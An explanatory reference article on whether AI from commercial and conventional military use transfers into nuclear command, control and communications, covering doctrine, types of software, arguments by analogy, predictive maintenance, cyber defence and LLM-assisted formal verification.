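# How commercial and conventional military AI carries over into nuclear-weapon systems

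## Nuclear weapon systems and the kinds of AI in question

A nuclear-weapon system consists of warheads, the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them, and the sensors, communications, people and procedures that maintain, control and use them. Nine states have such systems: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine have shown interest in bringing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024). Most AI comes from commercial firms that build it for civilian customers. Conventional forces adopt it next, for tasks that involve no nuclear weapons, and nuclear forces consider it last. Officials and analysts therefore reason about nuclear uses largely from experience with civilian and conventional military ones. How sound that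 reasoning is depends on the work a nuclear-weapon system involves and the kind of software proposed for it.

### A chain of work

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from planning to the decision to use them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the equipment, networks, procedures and people through which leaders exercise that authority. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired US Air Force general who set up the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, calls NC2 the "ways" and NC3 the "means". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that American NC3 has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a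 patchwork that grew over decades without a single design.

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control (NC2) into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, lists the same five under nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The difference matters little because NC3 exists to carry out NC2. Other states organise the work differently but have to do roughly the same jobs.

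Upkeep is one of them. In doctrine it is part of force management, which covers assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces and their weapons. Crews and technicians do this work every day, whether or not there is a crisis, and there is usually time for someone to catch a mistake in a maintenance forecast.

Situation monitoring includes watching for attack and gathering intelligence on other states' forces, possible targets and world events. Attack warning is the part done under time pressure, and the Department of Defense divides it into four steps. In surveillance, sensors detect and report an event. In correlation, analysts combine the reports with one another and with intelligence. In warning, operators check the automated displays by talking to the sensor sites. In assessment, a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. Satellites detect the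 heat of a rocket motor within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then track the missile in mid-flight.

Those two sensors matter because of dual phenomenology, a rule that an attack warning needs confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so something that causes a false alarm on the satellite, such as an odd reflection of sunlight, should not affect the radar. If, for illustration, each sensor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on a given night and their faults were unrelated, the chance of both giving a false alarm that night would be one in a million. That calculation does not hold if the two share a cause of error. Waiting for the second confirmation also takes time, because the radar cannot detect the missile until it comes within view.

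Planning is slower work. Planners start from presidential guidance, choose targets, estimate how each would stand up to a nuclear explosion, and match weapons to them. Much of this is already arithmetic on stored data. The department's measure of an attack's prospects, damage expectancy, is a product of four probabilities:

damage expectancy = (weapon works) × (weapon survives until launch) × (weapon gets through defences) × (weapon does the required damage on arrival)

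If each of the four probabilities were 90 per cent, damage expectancy would be about 66 per cent, which explains why planners assign two weapons to some targets. The formula is simple, but estimating its inputs requires judgement.

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and does not need the agreement of Congress or the military. In a crisis, the president would join an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior commanders, hear their assessment and options, and either choose a prepared war plan from a satchel that an aide keeps close by or, if there is time, ask for a new one. Carrying out the order is called force direction. Commanders send a coded message over landlines, undersea cables, relay aircraft and satellites to the crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, and the crews deliver the weapons. Force direction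 also includes stopping an operation and disabling weapons.

### Always and never

The whole chain must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the proper authority validly orders their use, and never launch or detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the same handbook. The two halves of the rule conflict, because every lock that prevents unauthorised use can also jam when a valid order arrives, and anything that speeds up a valid order will also speed up a mistaken one.

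For the warhead itself, the "never" requirement is a numerical limit. Until the enabling signals arrive, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident, such as an aircraft crash. Engineers meet these limits with deliberately simple hardware. One switch in the warhead operates only when it receives a particular pattern of electrical pulses that signals human intent. The weapon may not store that pattern, so a person has to enter it. Another switch operates only when the weapon has followed the right flight path. Other components are designed to fail in a fire before the switches do. Designers can analyse these parts one at a time and predict how each will fail, which matters more for safety than how well it performs.

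Crews are also constrained by locks and cannot launch a missile from a silo or a submarine without a code from outside. But none of this hardware protects against a leader's mistaken belief. If a false warning persuaded a president to launch, the order would be valid and the locks would open as designed.

### Thirty minutes, and who can afford to wait

A long-range missile from Russia would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast perhaps half that, according to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority. Bombers would have taken hours. A leader has only part of the missile's flight time to decide, because detection, confirmation, the conference call, the transmission of the order and the mechanical steps of launching take up the rest. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take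 in the information, review the options and choose.

That deadline applies only if a president wants to launch before the incoming warheads land, for fear of losing American missiles or the means of commanding them. A second-strike force, made up of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, removes much of this pressure. Submarines at sea are hard to find, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so the president could retaliate later. US policy therefore allows a president to "ride out" an attack, as Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, although any detonation on American soil would still be a catastrophe.

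Whether the United States should keep the option of prompt launch has long been debated. Critics note that American sensors and operators produced several false warnings during the Cold War, any of which could have started a nuclear war if a president had acted on it within the half hour. Defenders reply that the president can wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Both sides describe the same system but disagree about how a frightened president would use it. The debate also concerns only one route to nuclear use. In a conventional war that escalates gradually, as Shanahan notes, leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate, and the quality of the analysis they receive would then matter more than its speed.

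### Four kinds of software

Software could take over part of nearly every job described so far, and it took over parts of some long ago. Fixed-rule automation, machine learning trained for one task, language models and agents differ considerably in how they arrive at an output and in whether an engineer can tell from their code what they will do. Both differences matter for a system under the always/never requirement.

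Fixed-rule automation carries out instructions that programmers wrote. A warning program, for example, might alert the operator when a heat source exceeds a set brightness and moves in a specified way. Anyone with the code and enough time can work out what the program will do with a given input, so SIPRI describes such systems as predictable and transparent. But the rules cover only what their authors foresaw, and people have to keep rewriting them as circumstances change.

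In machine learning for a single task, programmers write a training procedure instead of rules for doing the task. The procedure runs through many examples, such as satellite photographs that people have marked as containing or not containing a missile launcher, and adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs match the markings. The finished model combines the pixels of a new photograph with those parameters to produce a score. The code specifies the arithmetic, but nobody can tell from reading it how the model will score an unfamiliar photograph, so engineers learn its behaviour mostly by testing it.

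A language model is a much larger product of the same approach. Its developers train it on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. In use, the software computes probabilities for the next fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents, draft plans and write code, and developers can specialise it afterwards with far less data than the original training took. Its behaviour is harder to work out from its code than that of a one-task model, because it has billions or even trillions of parameters and accepts anything a person can type. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that large models become harder to debug as they grow more complex, and that they can state falsehoods confidently.

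An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction at each step. Agents commonly run a language model in a loop. A program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out with a tool (a database search, a message, another piece of software), feeds the result back to the model and repeats. An engineer can read the loop's code and see which tools are available, but can't read the sequence of actions from it, because that depends on the model and on what the tools return. Shanahan expects that with advanced AI, enforcing prohibitions on agents will be far harder than assigning them tasks.

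The term "deterministic" confuses this comparison. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, list rule-based programs as examples and report that security planners have historically favoured systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. An image classifier with frozen parameters can also be deterministic, but knowing that it will always give the same photograph the same score does not tell an engineer how it will score a new one. Planners have wanted to predict how a system will behave in untested cases, which requires more than repeatability.

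Real products also mix the four kinds. For example, a trained model may score a radar track, and a fixed rule may then determine whether the score is high enough to alert someone. Reading the rule shows what score triggers an alert, but not how the model produces that score.

### Why "AI" is a confusing word here

Two publications from September 2025 seem to contradict each other. Mishra and Reiner wrote that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades, while Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures.

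Most of the disagreement about AI's history in nuclear systems comes from differing definitions. There is no universally agreed definition of an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) uses a deliberately broad one, covering any computer or computer-controlled robot that does tasks people commonly associate with intelligent beings. This includes everything from rudimentary "classic AI" to deep learning, the many-layered machine learning behind most recent advances. Under that definition, the SAGE air-defence computer network of the 1950s counts as AI, and so does the rule-based software that identifies missile launches and reports them to human operators. If "AI" means language models and agents, as it does in most current conversation, there is almost no history of its use in nuclear systems. Machine learning trained for one task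 falls in between, and claims about its use are the ones that most need specifics.

The two publications differ partly because of their definitions and partly because they draw the boundary of the nuclear system in different places. Shanahan's statement concerns direct integration, and he regards AI in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence sensors and conventional command networks, as almost certain. Mishra and Reiner include tools that feed information towards nuclear warning in their account of NC3. Their primer also describes expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It presents them as deterministic, and so well suited to nuclear command, but also as programs that use machine learning and improve with experience. A system that keeps changing with experience may respond differently to the same input over time.

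The United States is modernising much of its nuclear equipment. Dumbacher observes that most of the upgrades replace analogue systems with digital ones without necessarily adding machine learning or advanced automation, with likely exceptions in planning systems, the integration of intelligence data and early warning.

The ambiguity can mislead both supporters and opponents of AI in nuclear forces. People who argue that nuclear forces have used AI for decades, and can therefore use more of it, are citing the record of readable, rule-based programs as a reason to trust models whose behaviour nobody can read from their code. Under the broad definition, keeping all AI out of NC3 would mean switching off missile-warning software that has been in service since the Cold War.

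## What transfer means and why existing AI is taken as a template

Most reasoning about AI in nuclear forces treats the record of one system, usually from outside those forces, as evidence about another. When a model reads medical scans well, or drafts reports for an army headquarters, people expect a similar model to do similar work for a nuclear force. Whether they are right depends partly on what carries over from the old setting to the new one.

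Transfer is the movement of an AI product, method, output or working practice from one domain of use to another. Each has a different kind of track record. The division into these four routes is this reference's own, not an established scheme.

### Four routes

The simplest way for commercial AI to carry over is for a nuclear force to buy a product and install it. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest an example from site security in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. In the 1990s, when the United States helped former Soviet states secure their weapons and nuclear materials, protecting a site took extensive construction and a central station that passed on alarms by radio. Off-the-shelf smart-home sensors, which listen for breaking glass and alert several people's devices at once, could now do much of the same job. The buyer gets finished software, but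 it was designed for the vendor's intended customers. Its record in ordinary houses is relevant because the software is the same, but that record doesn't include attempts to steal a warhead.

Engineers can also take a method and retrain it on nuclear data. Andrew Fishberg, a robotics researcher at MIT, points out in his chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025) that a network design that detects tumours in scans could be repurposed to target missiles using satellite images. The design fixes only how the network's layers connect, so a new model trained from scratch has no track record of its own, even if the method has a long one. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the related point that an AI system is distinguished by the data it learns from, rather than by the software and chips used to train it.

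Fine-tuning falls between buying and retraining. Developers adjust a commercial model's trained parameters with further data, so the result keeps much of what the original model learned. Khlaaf and colleagues report that commercial laboratories already do this with armed forces, using military data. They argue that military AI may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial models, partly because adversaries can study the commercial model that a military version is based on.

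In the third kind of transfer, a conventional force's AI stays outside nuclear-weapon systems, but its output reaches people who make nuclear decisions. That output might be a report that missile launchers have left their base. The software may have a good record at its own job, but that record does not cover what a nuclear commander will conclude from the report.

Finally, an organisation can copy a working practice, such as a way of testing software, buying it or writing doctrine for its use. Fishberg wants those responsible for NC3 to learn from makers of self-driving cars, the first large industry that had to deal with physical danger from AI whose workings nobody can interpret. He would treat that industry's safety practices as a minimum, because car makers tolerate far more risk than nuclear forces do. Shaw and colleagues propose a nuclear innovation unit modelled on the Pentagon office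 that speeds up purchases of commercial technology, and an accelerator modelled on the Space Development Agency, a military satellite agency whose motto means "always faster". Their proposals would speed up adoption, whereas Fishberg's would slow it down.

### Three hard cases

An autopilot compares an aircraft's height and heading with those the pilot has set, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The same method works in an airliner and a bomber. An air force can transfer the product itself by buying the airliner's autopilot, or transfer only the method by having its engineers adapt it to the bomber's weight and handling. It is harder to say when the autopilot becomes part of a nuclear-weapon system, because some bombers can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Loading a nuclear bomb makes such a bomber a nuclear delivery vehicle without changing the software.

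People may still apply different rules to conventional and nuclear missions. McDonnell and colleagues write that the US Air Force reportedly explored making its new B-21 bomber able to fly without a crew. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the command in charge of the bombers, said he very much liked having a pilot in the loop for nuclear missions. An autopilot built for conventional missions could therefore need no technical change to fly nuclear ones and still not be allowed to fly them alone.

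A face-recognition model could transfer unchanged from a phone to the door of a weapons store, but the setting that suited the phone would not suit the door. The model turns a face into a list of numbers, measures how far that list is from a stored one, and accepts the person if the distance is below a threshold. A stricter threshold admits fewer of the wrong people but rejects more of the right ones. On a phone, a false rejection means only that the owner spends a few seconds typing a passcode. At a weapons store, as McDonnell and colleagues explain, a fault in one direction could give unauthorised people access to nuclear weapons, and a fault in the other could stop authorised personnel from carrying out a valid order. Each fault would violate one half of the always/never requirement.

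Suppose the staff of a general at a conventional headquarters use a chatbot to summarise incoming reports. If the summary stays there, nothing has transferred. If the general uses it to brief the president in a nuclear crisis, an output has transferred, possibly without the president knowing that software wrote it. One of the specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed worried about briefings of this kind. A language model can instantly produce a detailed and polished report, and the polish could lead a president to assume that subordinates had already exercised judgement over its contents. If a nuclear command buys the same chatbot, a product has transferred. If its officers only pick up the habit of skimming summaries instead of reading reports, a practice has transferred. An inventory of the AI installed in nuclear systems would include the purchased chatbot but not the general's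 briefing or the officers' habit.

### From nuclear programmes to commercial firms

Transfer once ran mostly the other way, from nuclear defence to civilian computing. SAGE, the American air-defence network of the late 1950s, combined data from hundreds of radars and directed fighter aircraft and missiles towards incoming bombers, tasks that had previously taken a lot of fast human work. The government could not buy such a system ready-made, so it paid to have one developed, and civilian computing later used the results. IBM, which built the SAGE computers, drew on the experience when it created a reservation system for American Airlines. Magnetic-core memory, which MIT engineers developed for SAGE's predecessor, became the standard computer memory for about two decades. In the 1960s the Minuteman nuclear missile programme was one of the first large customers for integrated circuits.

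Shaw and colleagues, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, describe how commercial firms have come to lead in many fields that governments once dominated. During the Cold War, a handful of governments paid for satellites, launch vehicles and supercomputers far beyond anything private companies had. SpaceX alone now has more than 8,000 satellites in orbit, whereas governments operated fewer than 500 in the 1990s. The lead in AI has similarly passed from governments to commercial firms.

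The reversal affects what a nuclear force gets when it adopts a technology. SAGE's engineers began with the problem of stopping nuclear-armed bombers and built a machine for it. Fishberg describes modern AI development as running backwards by comparison, with developers collecting huge amounts of data, applying a general method at scale and getting excellent results from a system they can't fully explain. A force that buys such a system gets one built around other customers' needs, but a very large number of people will have used it and run into many of its common faults before any officer does. Neither consideration obviously outweighs the other, and the balance probably differs between a maintenance tool and a warning system.

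The Nuclear Threat Initiative study is mainly about this changed environment. Its evidence comes from interviews with 32 specialists, including the director of a nuclear weapons laboratory, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the writer Cory Doctorow. Shaw and colleagues identified three risks from the interviews: new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces, new paths to nuclear use, and easier access to nuclear weapons for states and terrorists that lack them. They also identified three opportunities: more reliable attack warning, deterrent forces that are harder to disrupt, and better tools for arms control.

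They observe that weapons and delivery systems remain fairly insulated from technological change, while the world around them fills with sensors, data brokers and language models. They criticise the United States for planning to spend $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion largely on replacing Cold War designs. Congress, they argue, should set up a commission on nuclear security innovation and create incentives to bring in private firms.

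The study reports what well-informed people expect and does not claim to represent a consensus. It does not test any commercial tool in a nuclear role, such as the smart-home sensors at a weapons site. Because it deliberately considers AI together with drones, cheap rockets and other technologies, it is better evidence that commercial technology matters to nuclear forces than that AI in particular will transfer well.

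### The template argument

The usual explanation for AI's spread is that it is a general-purpose technology, one useful for many unrelated tasks. Fishberg, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Fishberg finds it hard to imagine AI staying out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) entirely, and thinks the open questions are who will introduce it, when and to what degree.

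There is a mathematical result behind the comparison, called the universal approximation theorem. Suppose that a task consists of turning an input x into an output f(x), where f is a continuous function, so that small changes in the input never make the output jump. Then for any permitted error ε greater than zero, however small, some neural network g satisfies

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε

for every x in a given bounded range. One family of software can therefore, in principle, do an enormous variety of jobs. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists. It does not guarantee that training will find the network, or that anyone has enough examples to train it with.

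People who treat existing AI as a template for nuclear AI seldom set out their whole argument. Assembled from its usual parts, it runs as follows:

1. Nuclear operations contain tasks that AI already does elsewhere.
2. What makes AI good at those tasks does not depend on the domain.
3. Success elsewhere is therefore evidence of success in nuclear use.
4. AI's failures carry over as well.
5. Nuclear-armed states can adopt AI for these tasks, and will.

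The claim about success is evidence but not proof, and it is no stronger than the two premises before it. The claim about failures makes it hard to cite only the benefits. The last premise is more about governments than software, and it could be false even if the others were true.

This is an argument from analogy. Philipp Rombach, in another chapter of the collection by Ahmed and colleagues, examines how writers on nuclear AI rely on the film *WarGames*, in which a computer nearly starts a nuclear war, and on a few Cold War false alarms and battlefield accidents. He cites the foreign-policy scholar Yaacov Vertzberger, who warns that people confuse the plausibility an analogy adds to an argument with the argument's validity. Rombach is thinking mostly of people who oppose AI in nuclear command, but the warning applies equally to enthusiasts who point to a successful tumour detector.

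### Do nuclear forces do work that AI already does?

The whole argument depends on its first premise, that nuclear tasks have counterparts elsewhere. In a study that the US State Department commissioned from CNA, a non-profit research organisation, McDonnell and colleagues divided nuclear operations in the United States, Russia and China into eight functions, from targeting to assessing the damage after a strike. They searched public sources in English, Russian and Mandarin for uses of AI in each function. In a matrix, they estimated how likely each use is and how far the country has taken it, with grades such as "exploring", "pursuing" and "implemented".

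The researchers then imagined the three countries' forces in about 2035. They started from high-end estimates of the arsenals, listed ways AI could help, and removed any they judged infeasible. Two day-long workshops followed, with different participants from government, universities and think tanks. Each group considered a loosely sketched conflict, discussed how the three AI-equipped forces might interact, and identified what could raise or lower the risk of nuclear use. McDonnell and colleagues meant the imagined forces as a starting point for discussion, not a forecast. They did not conclude whether AI would do more good than harm overall, because too much depended on exactly what each country did.

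Some tasks on the 2035 list, such as transcribing speech, translating foreign documents and protecting computer networks, support the premise directly because AI does them every day in civilian offices. Other tasks, such as finding hidden mobile missiles or predicting how an adversary's leaders will react to a military move, have only a loose civilian equivalent, if any.

The matrix is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because some entries already assume that nuclear forces follow conventional ones. The researchers gave roughly even odds that the United States was exploring AI to match nuclear weapons to targets, citing a US Army experiment with a similar tool for ground combat. They also thought it reasonable to assume that the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies were exploring software to predict conflicts, because universities and non-profit groups were already building it. Both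 guesses may be right, but they aren't independent evidence that AI moves from civilian and conventional work into nuclear work.

McDonnell and colleagues make the same assumption openly in their recommendations, which they describe as nested. Measures specific to nuclear operations sit inside efforts to make AI safer across the armed forces, and those sit inside basic research, with industry and other governments, on faults common to all AI. They nest them this way because they expect wider military uses and the civilian AI industry to shape nuclear uses. That is very plausible given where the software now comes from, though they assert it without testing it. It is also a weaker claim than the template argument needs, because conventional practice can influence nuclear practice without the two being alike. A nuclear force might, for example, ban an AI tool after seeing a conventional unit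 have an accident with it.

A more basic objection is that two tasks may look alike only because the description is loose. "Recognising objects in images" describes both a radiologist's work and the search for missile launchers. But hospitals take scans under controlled conditions, and doctors can check a finding with a biopsy. Missile crews hide their launchers and use decoys, and an analyst may never learn whether a detection was correct.

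Khlaaf and colleagues write that the networks behind commercial models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. This claim is too strong, because general-purpose language models now do many tasks for which nobody specifically trained them. But anyone who argues for transfer still has to show that the nuclear task is close enough to the ones a model already does.

More flexible software does not remove the difficulty. In 2023 McDonnell and colleagues described AI as narrow and brittle, well suited to structured tasks like image recognition but poorly suited to tasks that people cannot put in a form software can solve. They added that this might matter less if developers built more flexible systems, and language models have since greatly widened the range of tasks AI can handle. But a language model may still produce answers to questions that have no known right answer. The approximation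 theorem takes the function f as given. For photographs, f can assign the label "launcher" or "no launcher", and people can label thousands of examples. Nobody can write down the function that gives an adversary's response to the dispersal of nuclear bombers, or collect thousands of cases of it.

Defenders of the premise can reply that the objection, pushed far enough, would rule out every comparison. Two hospitals have different scanners and patients, so under a strict enough description they do not perform the same task, yet hospitals sensibly buy software that others have tested. The differences that matter are those that would change the correct output, the consequences of a mistake or the chance of catching one. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend a practice from safety engineering, which is to judge a system against a specific claim that a test could show to be false. "AI can monitor networks"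 is too vague to test in this way, but engineers could check, on a nuclear network as well as a commercial one, whether a program reports a lost connection within five seconds and raises at most one false alarm a month.

When tasks are stated this precisely, one nuclear job often turns out to be two. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a headquarters that loses contact with several early-warning sensors. The cause could be a technical fault or an attack, and an AI system that wrongly flagged a likely attack might push a leader towards escalation. Telephone companies already automate the task of noticing that sensors have stopped reporting, and that task changes little in a nuclear setting, so the premise is true of this part of the job. The premise is doubtful for the second part, explaining why the sensors stopped, because the makers of a telephone company's software had no reason to include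 a nuclear attack among the possible causes.

This reply supports much of the premise, because a nuclear force's daily work includes many jobs of the first kind, such as transcribing, translating, ordering parts and watching for broken connections. It is less helpful when programs depend on one another. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of software that builds up a picture of an enemy's air defences and passes it to a second program that plans a bomber's route. Each program might closely match something already in use elsewhere. But if the first malfunctions, the second may work correctly and still plan a route around defences that are not there. Testing each program separately against its counterpart would not reveal the problem.

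The premise is also only that some tasks in nuclear operations are ones AI does elsewhere. Deciding whether to use nuclear weapons has no counterpart in commercial or conventional work. Even if all five premises were true, the argument would not support handing that decision to software.

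## Maintenance, cyber defence, security and weapons science

The claim that nuclear forces do work that AI already does elsewhere is easiest to defend for jobs far from any launch decision, such as maintaining equipment, defending networks, guarding sites and doing laboratory research. Civilian organisations do close versions of all of these, but each job changes when it moves to a nuclear force, mainly in how much data it produces, how serious a mistake would be and how soon anyone would notice it.

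### Predicting when parts will fail

A mechanic can replace a part after it breaks, on a fixed schedule, or when there is evidence that it will soon fail, which is called predictive maintenance. The fullest public account of its military use is *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. In the audit's example, a tyre on a fixed schedule might be replaced every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. A predictive system uses sensor readings and the history of earlier tyres to time the replacement before the tyre becomes dangerous, without wasting much of its useful life.

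Developers train such a model on sensor readings from many copies of a part, together with records of when each copy failed. From these it estimates S(t), the share of parts in a given condition that last beyond age t. For a part that is still working:

chance of failure before next inspection = 1 − S(age at next inspection) ÷ S(age now)

If 95 per cent of similar parts last to a part's present age and 90 per cent last to the age it will be at the next inspection, the part has about a 5 per cent chance of failing before that inspection. Replacing it early makes sense if that chance, multiplied by the cost of a failure, exceeds the cost of early replacement. At 5 per cent, a $10,000 replacement is worthwhile if a failure would cost more than about $200,000.

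One airline claims that more than 95 per cent of its system's warnings are valid, and another company estimates that predictive maintenance cut its disruptions by 30 to 50 per cent. These are the industry's own figures. The airline's figure also covers only the warnings its system gave, so it would be just as high if the system had missed half of all failures.

Conventional forces report gains too. US Air Force officials credited the method with eliminating 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance and saving $1.2 million on eight C-5 cargo aircraft in less than two years. They estimated that it saved $5 million in two years on ten B-1 bombers, which no longer carry nuclear weapons. The Navy and Marine Corps avoided an estimated 29 emergency landings by replacing faulty parts, including cracked bearings, in helicopters such as the H-1. In F/A-18 fighters and a related aircraft, episodes in which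 crews suffered from lack of oxygen or changes in cabin pressure rose from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017. The Navy says these episodes fell by about 80 per cent after it introduced a predictive tool in 2019.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from the services that run the programmes. Army officials told GAO that they lacked the metrics and historical data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness. The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, but twenty years later no service regularly replaced parts based on forecasts. In 2024 the Army told GAO that work on metrics for evaluating the method might take place in 2027. Nuclear forces would therefore be adopting a method that is only partly established in conventional forces.

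US officers have proposed predictive maintenance for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), a defence news article from TWZ, reports that Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested at a panel analysing historical data to plan upgrades and reduce unexpected interruptions. The suggestion was for future work and came with no results. The Navy has been more cautious with its own nuclear equipment. Its 2022 guidance requires predictive maintenance on ships and submarines where it is feasible and worth the cost, but allows exclusions for nuclear propulsion and ballistic missile systems.

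### Why small, idle fleets are hard to learn from

An airline's engines run every day, and there are thousands of them. A nuclear force has few copies of most things and tries not to use them. Suppose that each of 14 submarines carries one copy of a part and none fails in a year. The true failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent a year, because 14 parts with that rate would all survive about one year in twenty:

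(1 − 0.19)¹⁴ ≈ 0.05

With 10,000 copies and no failures, the same reasoning would put the limit on the failure rate at about 0.03 per cent. A predictive model also has to learn which readings come before a failure, and a fleet with no failures provides no examples.

Failures in idle equipment are also hard to date. A pump in daily use is noticed as soon as it breaks, but a part in a stored missile may fail months before a test reveals it, so the records give only a range of possible dates. Old equipment keeps reaching ages that no earlier copy has reached, which causes distribution shift, a difference between the data the model was trained on and the data it is used on. New parts fitted during modernisation have no service history.

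Engineers can fill some of the gaps in failure data by running spare parts until they fail, or by using data from similar equipment elsewhere. The generators and air conditioning at a missile base probably fail much as they do in an office building, so a commercial model might work for them with little change. A part made only for one missile has no similar equipment to draw on. The Navy used similar reasoning with its conventional ships, starting with a class of destroyers partly because their historical data were more reliable.

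A forecast of when a part will fail could be more useful to a nuclear force than to an airline, partly because the force's parts can be harder to replace. An airline can usually buy a replacement within days, but the original manufacturer of a part for a Cold War system may have closed. A year's warning could give someone time to make a new one. The conventional services have started to let units order parts before the old ones break. Many supply rules had discouraged this because they were written for parts that had already broken.

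### Cyber defence

Cyber defence is one of the few areas where AI is already entering American NC3. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, but they cite NC3 cybersecurity as an example of continuing progress.

One established method is anomaly detection, in which a program records which machines on a network normally exchange messages, how often and in what quantity, then raises an alert when traffic departs from that pattern. This should be easier on a nuclear network, which connects known machines for known purposes, than on a company network, which changes constantly as staff install software and travel. But traffic on a nuclear network will also change sharply for legitimate reasons in a real crisis, and a model trained on quiet years might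 then produce a burst of false alarms. Acting on a false alarm would be more serious in NC3 than at a bank, because isolating a suspicious computer might block a valid order.

On the panel that TWZ reported, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command went further and proposed that AI choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces that would carry it out. Telephone and internet companies have routed traffic automatically for decades, but this software would be handling launch orders, so it would be hard to keep calling it a support tool. Neuman warned that if someone corrupted the data, there would be no way to tell whether the output was right.

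Language models have also become good at finding flaws in software before an attacker does. Anthropic used one of its Claude models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The model reported an estimated 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity. Security specialists checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6 per cent were real.

Repair is much slower. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November 2026 it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to the projects concerned and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) identifies verifying, ranking and patching flaws as the bottleneck. That bottleneck would probably be worse in a nuclear system, where engineers have to test each change against the rest of the system before installing it. A long list of known but unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to an attacker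 who stole it.

### What a software proof guarantees

A mathematical proof can show, within limits, that software has no remaining flaws, which searching for flaws can't do. Until recently, such proofs took too much effort for most software. Specialists needed about twenty person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

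The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that developers already use to feed a library random input and see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the process turns each test into a theorem. It compiles the test and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors, and for code in the languages C and C++ it adds checks that turn hidden memory errors into visible crashes. It then generates a statement along these lines:

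for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, and every modelled response of the operating system, the program ends normally

Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a separate program, Rocq, checks every step. When Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the statement for the repaired version. The project covered 239 tests and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, and random testing would be unlikely to find them.

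Rocq rejects a faulty proof regardless of who wrote it, so nuclear forces would not have to trust Claude or give much weight to its record on other code. Andrew Fishberg, in the collection by Ahmed and colleagues, argues that good average performance is not enough for NC3 and that decision-makers need provable guarantees about the worst case. A language model can write proofs that provide such guarantees for ordinary software, although it cannot guarantee its own answers in this way.

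A proof guarantees only what its theorem states, which may be less than an engineer assumes. Lim and colleagues built a small library to show this. It holds 64 bytes, and a user asks for 40 bytes, then another 40. Only 24 remain for the second request, but the library checks the request against the full 64, copies 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test makes only one request, so a proof that the test never crashes is correct even though the library has a dangerous bug. Lim and colleagues propose tests that cover every legitimate order of requests, and have written them for 29 libraries. Proving that these tests never crash is harder, so they have published them as a challenge to others.

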